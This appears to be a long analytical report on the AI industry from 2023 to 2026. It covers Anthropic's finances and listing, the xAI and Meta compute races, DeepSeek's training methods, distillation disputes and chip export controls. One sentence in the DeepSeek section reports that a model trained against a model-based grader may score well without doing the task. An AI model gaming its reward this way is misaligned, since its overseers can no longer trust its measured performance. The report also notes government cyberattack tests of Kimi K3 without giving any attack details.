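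The US Justice Department went furthest, proposing to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies after winning its case over Google's search monopoly, but it later dropped the idea. Data Center Dynamics reported from court documents that Google then owned 14 per cent of Anthropic and could own no more than 15 per cent, with no votes, board seats or board observers. These limits are a fair reason to think Google did not control its rival. But all these decisions came when Google had invested about $3 billion, before its offer of $40 billion.

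### Coding and business customers

OpenAI had the consumers, so Anthropic sold mainly to companies. Amodei argues that selling to companies also produces better models. He told the Big Technology Podcast in 2025 that raising a model from undergraduate to graduate level in biochemistry means nothing to 99 per cent of consumers, but that a drug company such as Pfizer might find the better model ten times more valuable.

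Programming was the best place to start because it suits reinforcement learning and software companies will pay for a tool that saves their engineers' time. Anthropic charges most business customers by the token, and a model that works on a programming task for an hour uses far more tokens than one answering a question.

The first Claude was much weaker than GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, was the first to compete seriously with it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed in June. Amodei said in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* that the best score on SWE-bench, a test made of real software faults, rose from 3 per cent to about 50 per cent in the first ten months of 2024. He expected it to reach 90 per cent a year later, but Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 81 per cent in November 2025.

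Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, along with Claude Code, which edits and runs a customer's programs itself. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. In April, Anthropic released Mythos, its most powerful model at the time, only to selected partners because of its cyberattack capabilities.

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) credits Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 with taking Anthropic to 32 per cent of business use, ahead of Google at 20 per cent and OpenAI at 25 per cent, down from half in 2023. In coding, Anthropic had 42 per cent. These numbers match a survey by Menlo Ventures, which has billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, so they deserve some caution. The audited revenue is better evidence. The last row below combines figures from Mowshowitz and from Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026), and its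 profit figure excludes some costs that the other rows include.

| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | −$2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | −$8.06 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | −$1.67 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | +$0.97 billion |
| July to September 2026 | About $16.9 billion | About +$1.8 billion, adjusted |

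Anthropic's revenue in 2023 was $41 million. In late 2025 it hoped to reach annualized revenue of about $26 billion during 2026, and it passed $30 billion in April. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, almost as much as OpenAI had told investors to expect for the whole year. Existing customers account for much of the growth. Those already paying in September 2025 spent about nine times as much a year later, and the number paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900.

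Anthropic's early losses were deliberate. Amodei gives the example of a model that costs $100 million to train in 2023 and brings in $200 million in 2024. The model makes money, but if the company spends $1 billion on its successor in 2024, it reports a loss of $800 million that year. The company as a whole makes a profit only when its revenue exceeds the cost of the next model, as Anthropic's did in the second quarter of 2026.

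Growth then slowed from 144 per cent in one quarter to about 45 per cent in the next. Mowshowitz blames the models, at least in part. Users disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, some companies objected to how long Anthropic kept their data when they used Claude Fable, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Summer is also a quiet season for business software. If he is right, Anthropic's customers notice within months when its models fall behind, and its strong position in coding protects it only to a limited extent.

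### The listing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed to go public, a week before OpenAI did the same. It published its prospectus on 26 October and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX had initially raised in June. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the shares closed their first day at $97.17, which valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion. Reports of $2 trillion use the opening price of $111.50.

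Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that involved no spending. The company had borrowed from investors through notes that convert into shares. As Anthropic's value rose, the shares it owed them became worth more, and accounting rules required it to record that increase as a loss.

Google and Amazon own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but their shares carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. DeepMind's founders had sold their whole company to Google and then spent years asking it for independence, whereas Anthropic's founders sold only parts of theirs, to several rivals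 at once, and kept the votes.

The trust is weaker than its majority on the board suggests because, as Mowshowitz points out, the founders and employees together can overrule it. In 2023, OpenAI's directors found that they could not dismiss a chief executive whom the staff wanted to keep. Anthropic's rules formally give its founders and employees a similar power.

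## xAI and Meta spend their way towards the frontier, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's founders had to persuade other companies to pay for their chips. Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had far more money of their own, so their labs are close to a test of how far spending alone can take a developer. Musk founded xAI in 2023, five years after he left OpenAI's board and after GPT-4 had gone on sale. Meta had run a respected research lab since 2013, but it fell well behind in 2025 and then rebuilt its AI work with some of the largest pay offers any company has made to engineers. xAI held first place on one index for about a month, while Meta has reached second place at best.

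### Colossus

Musk started xAI with 11 co-founders, most of them from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Their first model, Grok-1, came out in November 2023 and scored 73 per cent on the exam-style MMLU test, against 86.4 per cent for GPT-4. To close that gap, xAI wanted a much larger training run, which required a very large number of chips working in one place.

xAI built its data centre, Colossus, in a closed Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Fortune (2024) reported in September that Colossus held 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, more than any other single cluster, and that Musk said it took 122 days to build. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* reports that xAI then doubled it to around 200,000 GPUs in about 92 more days.

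xAI saved time at almost every step. It took over an existing building, and it treated the liquid-cooled rack of GPUs as a standard unit, so that expanding meant repeating an installation and not redesigning the hall. It also generated most of its own electricity on the site, because a large new connection to the grid can take years. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on large computers, cites Nvidia's figure of 19 days between the arrival of the first rack and the start of training. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share prospectus of the company that now owns xAI, SpaceX puts the usual time for a new 100-megawatt data centre at about two years.

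The people of Memphis bore some of the burden of xAI's expansion. Lockwood notes that the region's air had already exceeded federal pollution limits for three years in a row when xAI arrived with its gas turbines. For its second data centre, xAI put turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get permission faster, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

SpaceX says it brought the first cluster of Colossus 2 online in 91 days, but the count depends on the start date. Epoch AI's satellite images show workers clearing land at the end of February 2025, and Epoch dates the first working cluster to around 19 October, nearly eight months later. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* gives six months to reach 200 megawatts, compared with about 15 months for similar projects by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. Even at nearly eight months,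 xAI took about half as long as those rivals.

By August 2026 Colossus 2 had the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, and Epoch AI estimated its cost at $35.8 billion.

### Grok against its rivals

Colossus seemed successful at first. Grok 3, which xAI trained there, took first place on Arena in February 2025. Grok 4 followed in July and scored 73 on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both on 70. It kept the lead until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. One Useful Thing's list of the twenty models that have held the lead includes no Grok model, so whether xAI ever led depends on the measure.

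A year later xAI was behind again. It released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, and Musk conceded that Anthropic's Fable was "definitely better", according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Records 3-Day Slide*. He argued that most tasks do not need a model that good. On SWE Bench Pro, a programming test, Grok 4.5 scored 64.7 per cent, ahead of GPT-5.5 but behind Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. On DeepSWE, another programming test, it scored 53 per cent, behind all three. But it cost only $6 per million output tokens, when Anthropic charged $25 for Opus 4.7. The investor Tunguz notes on his blog that it ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's index, within six points of the leader.

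Opinions about xAI change quickly. The company released its next version, Grok 4.6, on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). *How cooked is Gemini?*, a Birchtree blog post from that month, calls the model "pretty darn good" and says that barely a month earlier people had expected xAI to give up on models and just sell server capacity.

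### The founders leave and SpaceX takes over

By then most of the people who had started xAI with Musk were no longer running it. Kyle Kosic went back to OpenAI in 2024. Christian Szegedy and Igor Babuschkin left in 2025, and Greg Yang stepped back in January 2026 because of illness. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left in February 2026, days after SpaceX bought the company, so half of the original twelve had gone in under three years. Grok 4 came out before most of these departures and Grok 4.5 after them. This timing fits the idea that losing them hurt xAI, but rivals also improved a great deal in that year, and public evidence doesn't separate the two causes.

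Musk's xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) gives $1.25 trillion as the value of the combined company. Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026) gives the same figure as the value of the deal, which is less plausible.

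xAI gained a richer owner. SpaceX's Starlink satellite-internet business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, while the AI unit, which includes X, lost $6.4 billion. In March SpaceX borrowed $20 billion and used it to repay the debts of X and xAI, including notes on which xAI had been paying 12.5 per cent interest. The new loan cost at most 1.75 percentage points more than a standard market rate. In June SpaceX sold shares to the public.

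The table shows the AI unit's spending and revenue. The spending figures come from Phillips (2026), *The Eye-Watering Sum SpaceX Spent Last Year Reveals What's Really Coming Next*; Tunguz; and Sriram (2026), *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. The revenue figures come from SpaceX's prospectus, SiliconANGLE (2026) and Sriram.

| Period | Capital expenditure on AI | Revenue of the AI unit |
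|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.5 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 2024 | $5.6 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 2025 | $12.7 billion | $3.2 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $7.7 billion | $0.8 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $15.8 billion | $2.6 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.4 billion | $7.6 billion |

Nearly all the revenue in 2023 and 2024 came from X's advertising, subscriptions and data. Spending totaled almost $59 billion, more than two-thirds of it after the merger.

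SpaceX also agreed to buy Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, for $60 billion in shares. It wanted Cursor's customers and their usage data, which shows what programmers asked for, which suggestions they kept and whether the code worked. SpaceX expects this data to improve Grok.

### Renting chips to a rival

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic was short of compute. Dario Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth but was growing at a rate of 80-fold a year, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). In May Anthropic took over all of the original Colossus, which had more than 220,000 GPUs.

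According to SpaceX's prospectus, the contracts give Anthropic about 325,000 GPUs in total across both data centres, for which it pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after a lower rate in May and June. That is $15 billion a year, more than the AI unit's capital expenditure in 2025, or roughly $5.30 an hour for each GPU.

Musk said he was willing to lease out Colossus 1 because xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026). LeoDex's *SpaceX leases Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic after GPU latency issues* instead attributes the lease to delays in sending data between Colossus 1 and sites more than 10 miles away, which kept xAI from using them together for Grok. LeoDex is a weak source, and Musk's explanation is incomplete. If Colossus 1 supplies 220,000 of the 325,000 leased GPUs, the other 105,000 must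 come from Colossus 2. That is about a quarter of the 440,000 GPUs that Epoch AI's history of the site implies for June. So xAI was renting out part of its newest data centre while it trained Grok-5 there.

A shortage of chips is therefore unlikely to explain Grok's position in 2026. xAI trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of GPUs, a small part of what it owned. It also needed fewer GPUs to serve users than it might have hoped, because the Grok app's average daily users fell by 28 per cent between April and early July, according to PYMNTS. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* describes the Anthropic deal as a way to earn money from unused capacity.

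Anthropic could lose this supply. After the first three months, either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Musk has also reserved the right to take the chips back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, and Willison points out that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm.

Other developers have since become customers, including Google and the start-up Reflection AI. Google's contract is reportedly worth $30 billion, according to Nairametrics. Most of the AI unit's $7.6 billion in revenue from July to September came from renting out compute, and Sriram concludes that the unit's business is closer to a cloud provider's than to an AI lab's. SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.79 billion that quarter, its first as a public company (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Starlink and the rest of the connectivity business supplied $2.37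 billion of it.

Reports differ on SpaceX's capital expenditure for the last quarter of 2026. Fakti's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue* says the finance chief expects $35 billion to $40 billion, while Sriram says it should stay near the previous quarter's $19.6 billion. Sriram's figure fits better with the forecast Gerut cites of about $70 billion for the year, which would leave about $22 billion for the last quarter, since SpaceX had spent $48 billion by September.

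### Meta's first lab and the Llama models

Yann LeCun's research lab at Facebook, as Meta was then called, produced tools that its competitors still depend on. The best known is PyTorch, a free software library that has become one of the most common ways to build neural networks. Meta was less good at turning research into products. According to Capacity's *Meta’s AI struggles*, it shelved a chat assistant called M in 2018 because M relied heavily on human helpers, and it withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after only days because of its mistakes. Galactica failed in November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

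In 2023 Meta found a role that suited it better, as the developer that gave its models away. It published the parameters of its Llama models, and thousands of researchers and start-ups built on them. Meta makes its money from advertising, so it gave up little revenue, and it gained goodwill and many outside engineers who knew its software, though competitors could use the models too. By July 2024 Meta was close to the best, reporting a score of 88.6 per cent on the MMLU benchmark for the largest Llama 3.1 model, compared with 88.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

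Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a disappointment, even though Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Arena. A lack of chips does not explain this, since Zuckerberg had told investors in October 2024 that Meta was training Llama 4 on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, about as many as Colossus had when it opened. Capacity describes staff departures and disagreements over priorities, but these are also common in successful labs, so they are at best part of the explanation.

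### Meta buys a new team

Zuckerberg responded in June 2025 by paying $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. As part of the deal, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta also offered some engineers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to iTnews' *Meta unveils first AI model from superintelligence team*. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it considered about $10 million per scientist a fair price.

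Jones (2025), in *Meta’s new hires offer a peek into superintelligence plans*, found from the new team's career histories that the largest share came from OpenAI, followed by Google and its DeepMind unit. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", but also hinted that the company was reconsidering their pay. Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on ChatGPT at OpenAI, became the new lab's chief scientist.

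Meta split its AI work into four groups: large models, products, data centres and LeCun's older research lab. According to Capacity, this was reportedly the fourth big reorganisation in six months. LeCun left at the end of the year to start his own company. Meanwhile the new team spent nine months rebuilding how Meta pretrains its models, changing the model design, training procedure and choice of data.

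### Muse

The first result was Muse Spark, in April 2026. It scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. The two Llama 4 models had scored 18 and 13. Meta described Muse Spark as small and fast by design, so the higher score did not come simply from training the largest model Meta could.

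Muse Spark was much weaker at office work. It was rated 1,427 on the index's test of such tasks, against 1,676 for GPT-5.4. If those ratings work as Arena's do, the graders would prefer GPT-5.4's work about four times in five. Meta also kept the model's parameters private, which it had not done with Llama, though Wang said the company planned to open future versions.

In October Meta released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full, which it had trained at Prometheus, a new data centre of about a gigawatt. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* gives these scores on Artificial Analysis's index:

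| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 53 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 52 |

Business Today's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Wonder* adds that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 was level with Muse Wonder Full. Muse Wonder scored 52, the same as Muse Spark in April, and GPT-6 Astra scored barely higher, so the index presumably became harder in between. Scores from the two dates should not be compared.

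Meta's lead over OpenAI and Google also varied by subject. Muse Wonder Full scored 13.1 on a test of legal work, compared with 8.6 for GPT-6 Astra. In finance it beat Fable 5.1 by only 0.2 points, and in health it ranked behind both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, so the October ranking may already be out of date.

### What the money bought

| | xAI | Meta |
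|---|---|---|
| Start | New company, 2023 | Research lab, 2013; rebuilt from June 2025 |
| Time to near the frontier | About two years, to Grok 4 | Ten months from the rebuilding, to Muse Spark |
| Known spending | Nearly $59 billion of capital expenditure on AI to September 2026, including X | $14.3 billion for the Scale AI stake, plus pay and data centres |
| Largest data centre | Colossus 2, 946 megawatts | Prometheus, about a gigawatt |
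| Best place on Artificial Analysis's index | First, July 2025 | Second, October 2026 |

Meta began its rebuilding with data centres, thousands of engineers and a decade of research, while xAI began with twelve people, which helps explain why Meta looks faster. Counted from the first Llama model, Meta took more than three years to reach second place and fell back once on the way. About two years of very heavy spending took each lab from far behind to within a few points of the leaders. That is strong evidence that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cannot rely on a head start alone to keep out a rich competitor.

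The results of early 2025 suggest that chips weren't the only thing that mattered. Meta and xAI both had clusters of at least 100,000 H100s, and they released Llama 4 and Grok 3 within two months of each other. Grok 3 topped Arena, while Llama 4 flopped. The comparison is imperfect, since xAI had doubled Colossus by then and Meta was building models that outsiders could run on their own machines. Still, the difference in results was much larger than any known difference in hardware.

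Meta's next changes suggest that a company can also buy better methods by hiring the people who know them. Its new engineers came largely from the labs it was chasing, and it says the pretraining they redesigned gets more capability out of the same compute. But Meta replaced its leaders, staff, training recipe and main data centre within about a year, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed, or whether pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars produced more than ordinary high salaries would have.

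The costs are even harder to compare. SpaceX's figure for capital expenditure on AI includes X and many chips that it now rents to others. Meta spent about $72 billion on capital projects in 2025, but it uses the same data centres to choose the posts and advertisements that its 3.5 billion users see. Neither company publishes the cost of training any Grok or Muse model, including failed runs and salaries.

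## DeepSeek and the Chinese labs follow with fewer chips, 2023 to 2026

On 20 January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok 3, a much smaller lab called DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, China, published R1, a reasoning model about as good as the first one OpenAI had announced. DeepSeek had used 2,048 chips to train the model R1 was built on. Each chip was weaker than the H100s that xAI and Meta were using by the hundred thousand. Liang Wenfeng had founded DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it from his hedge fund, so it could do research without first finding customers, much as DeepMind did with Google's money.

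DeepSeek used weaker chips because of American export controls. In October 2022 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 that did AI calculations just as fast but exchanged data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed. A year later the government banned sales of the H800 to China as well.

### Using part of the network

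DeepSeek released V3, the model on which it built R1, in December 2024. In an ordinary Transformer every parameter helps to process every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only about 37 billion of them, or 5.5 per cent. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it works like this:

1. In 58 of the network's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced one large block of parameters with 256 small ones, the experts, and added one more that every token uses.
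2. When a token reaches such a layer, a small router scores each of the 256 experts for that token.
3. Only the eight experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their results.
4. After each training step, the program lowers the scores of overworked experts and raises those of idle ones, because the router would otherwise send nearly everything to a few favourites.

Training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of 6 × parameters used per token × tokens. It would have taken 18 times as many if each token had used the whole network.

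But the GPUs must still hold all 671 billion parameters in memory, and each token's data must travel to whichever GPUs hold its experts. The H800 was bad at moving data, and without changes V3's training would have spent about as long on communication as on calculation. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to four machines per layer, scheduled the work so that the GPUs sent data while they calculated, and set aside 20 of the 132 processors in each GPU to manage communication.

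The basic idea was not new. Google had used it for translation in 2020, and Mistral published a model of this kind in January 2024. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) therefore concludes that V3's design was not a surprise.

### Shorter numbers

Labs usually trained models with numbers stored in 16 bits, but DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed and saves a lot of memory. The 8-bit numbers are less precise: between 1 and 2, DeepSeek's format can hold only values in steps of 0.125, so it would store 1.3 as 1.25.

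The format also covers a narrow range, so the program has to rescale numbers to fit. If a whole table shares one scale, a single huge number can make the others round to zero. DeepSeek gave a separate scale to each group of 128 intermediate results and each 128-by-128 block of parameters, so an outlier could affect only its own group or block. The H800 kept only about 14 bits when it summed 8-bit products, which produced errors of nearly 2 per cent in one of DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total into 32-bit storage after every 128 numbers. In trials on smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25 per cent of what 16-bit training gave.

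### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek published the time its 2,048 H800s spent on V3, with a cost that assumes a rent of $2 an hour for each GPU:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

V3's final training run comes to about eight weeks on the 2,048-GPU cluster. DeepSeek states that the cost total excludes its earlier research and its experiments with designs, methods and data. DeepSeek had tested V3's main design in an earlier model, V2, before the final run. The total also excludes salaries and the later training that produced R1. At the same rent, the 2,048 GPUs would cost about $36 million for a full year.

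The $5.6 million figure can fairly be compared with what another lab spent on one final training run, but not with the tens of billions that xAI or Meta spent on data centres. Part of the saving also came from timing, because good methods had spread by late 2024, and only the rest reflects DeepSeek's own efficiency.

### Learning from checkable answers

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 130 days later. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek published R1's parameters and explained its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

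The first version, R1-Zero, started from V3's pretrained model and had no human-written solutions to copy. For each problem in mathematics, programming or logic, the model produced 16 attempts. A program checked the final answers, or ran the code against test cases, and gave each attempt a reward. It then compared each attempt with the other 15:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

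If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gets four of its 16 attempts at a problem right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, and limits how far a single update can go. DeepSeek did this for 10,400 steps with 32 problems at a time, or about 5.3 million attempts. The older standard method also trains a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward. DeepSeek didn't need that network because it compared the answers within each group.

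On AIME, an American mathematics contest for school pupils, the model's score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Over the same period, its answers grew much longer and it rechecked its work more often, though DeepSeek had not programmed it to do either.

The method depends on a strong starting model, because if all 16 attempts at a problem fail, none is better than the others and the model learns nothing from it. DeepSeek reports that when a model rather than a program awards the points, the model being trained may find ways to score well without doing the task. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, about 805,000 other examples and more reinforcement learning. R1 improved little on V3 in software engineering, where checking an answer takes much longer.

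By one measure, this training closed much of the gap within weeks. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb puts V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, nearly ten months behind the closed models. R1, released less than a month later, was about four months behind on a different index. According to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*, DeepSeek's app briefly overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store and Nvidia's shares fell by almost 20 per cent.

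### Did the Chinese labs copy American models?

*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and a third Chinese lab, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot check the accusations because the accusers hold the account records.

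A total of 150,000 exchanges is tiny compared with V3's pretraining data, but it could still matter in post-training. The 805,000 examples that DeepSeek used late in R1's training came to about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03 per cent of the amount used to pretrain V3.

DeepSeek answers the charge in its R1 paper, writing that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but DeepSeek denies adding any on purpose. It says its own models produced most of the 805,000 examples. Other leading Chinese labs also reject the charge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

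The argument resumed in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, according to the Indian Express article *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. It scored close to the best American models on popular tests but did much worse at hacking. In a joint British and American government assessment reported in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), K3 failed to run its own code by exploiting any of 41 recent flaws in a browser component, while the best closed models succeeded with about 20 on average. It completed a full attack on a simulated company network in one of ten tries, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

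The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that this unevenness, which also appeared in mathematics, could be a sign of distillation. That is plausible, because a model trained on copied answers would presumably improve most at whatever its developer had copied. But a lab that focused on programming would get much the same pattern. AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, offers an explanation along those lines, in which American labs pay enormous sums for new sets of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and the labs following them, many of them Chinese, later buy the same sets at a steep discount. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi thinks distillation from Claude was "clearly part of the story" but far from all of it, and also points to the model's size.

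Some distillation probably took place, but nobody outside the labs knows how much of any model's ability came from it, or how good K3 or R1 would have been without it. Outsiders cannot work this out from the published parameters, which do not include the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) counted sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with its data recipe.

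A better test of how much copying mattered may be under way. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and if the Chinese labs had relied heavily on it, they should now fall further behind. But the US government also made it harder for them to rent chips that autumn, so a wider gap could have either cause.

### Three months behind, or six to seven

Four Chinese labs stand out at the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware, TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) describe their models in detail.

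| Lab | Main model | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November | Strongest open-weight model overall |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max, November | Not open-weight; available only through Alibaba's service |
| Zhipu, also known as Z.ai | GLM-5.3, August | Strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity; reportedly delaying releases for lack of chips |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's |

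noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Zhipu as stating that GLM-5.3 uses the same pretrained model as its predecessor and that every gain came from post-training. That is a cheap way to improve when chips are scarce.

Raschka measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding the first public closed model to reach its score on an Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's parameters on 4 November. The lag grows daily until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. By then, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

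Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity as of 16 October. Timing explains a little of the difference between estimates, since K3.1 Pro was not yet out and Epoch AI used GLM-5.3. The subject measured explains more, since Epoch AI also found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026.

One likely reason is that labs can train towards well-known public tests, most of which cover programming, science and office work. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the LessWrong forum, compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. If that holds generally, Raschka's figure of three months understates the gap.

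Chinese models do not always lag most in cybersecurity. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, but similar in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

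Indices can also exaggerate a change. By Mozilla's count, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's main index on 1 September. In late November Tom's Hardware found Kimi K3.1 Pro 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, with 47 to its 65. The American models had improved, but Artificial Analysis had also switched to tests that suited the Chinese models less well.

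### Two readings of the export controls

The controls seem to limit what Chinese labs can build and sell. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days of announcing K3. In November 2026, after the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, Reuters reported that Zhipu had delayed its releases, while Bloomberg found spare capacity at data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware, which relays both reports, warns that the gap could widen to nine months. Huawei's chips are a poor substitute so far. Its coming Ascend 950DT will do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, against 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin.

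The chip shortage may have helped the Chinese labs by pushing them to do more with less. V3 is the best evidence for this, and Moonshot claims that K3's design turns extra compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's did. But of V3's main savings, only the workarounds for slow links between chips clearly came from the export controls. A lab with unlimited H100s would also have wanted to use fewer parameters per token and store numbers in fewer bits. Efficiency also doesn't make up for the shortage, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and American labs can apply them to many more chips.

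An older case suggests that both readings can be right about different industries. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) describes how the US signalled in 1948 that it would tightly control exports of the first electronic computers. Sweden, which had planned to buy American machines, built its own from a Princeton design, and in 1953 it briefly had the fastest computer in the world. After the US relaxed its controls in the 1960s, IBM entered the Swedish market and its competition helped crush the country's computer industry. By that analogy, the controls hurt DeepSeek and Moonshot but protect Huawei, and selling Nvidia's best chips to China again would help the two labs and hurt Huawei.

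## Google's recovery, its missing flagship of 2026 and Gemini 4

Google designs its own chips, pays for them out of advertising revenue and has enough to rent some to Anthropic. It ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index in February 2026, but in July Kimi K3, from Moonshot, a Chinese lab short of chips, ranked above every model Google offered. Google was first again at the end of October. Its money, chips and customers hardly changed over those months, so they cannot easily explain why it fell behind.

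### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3

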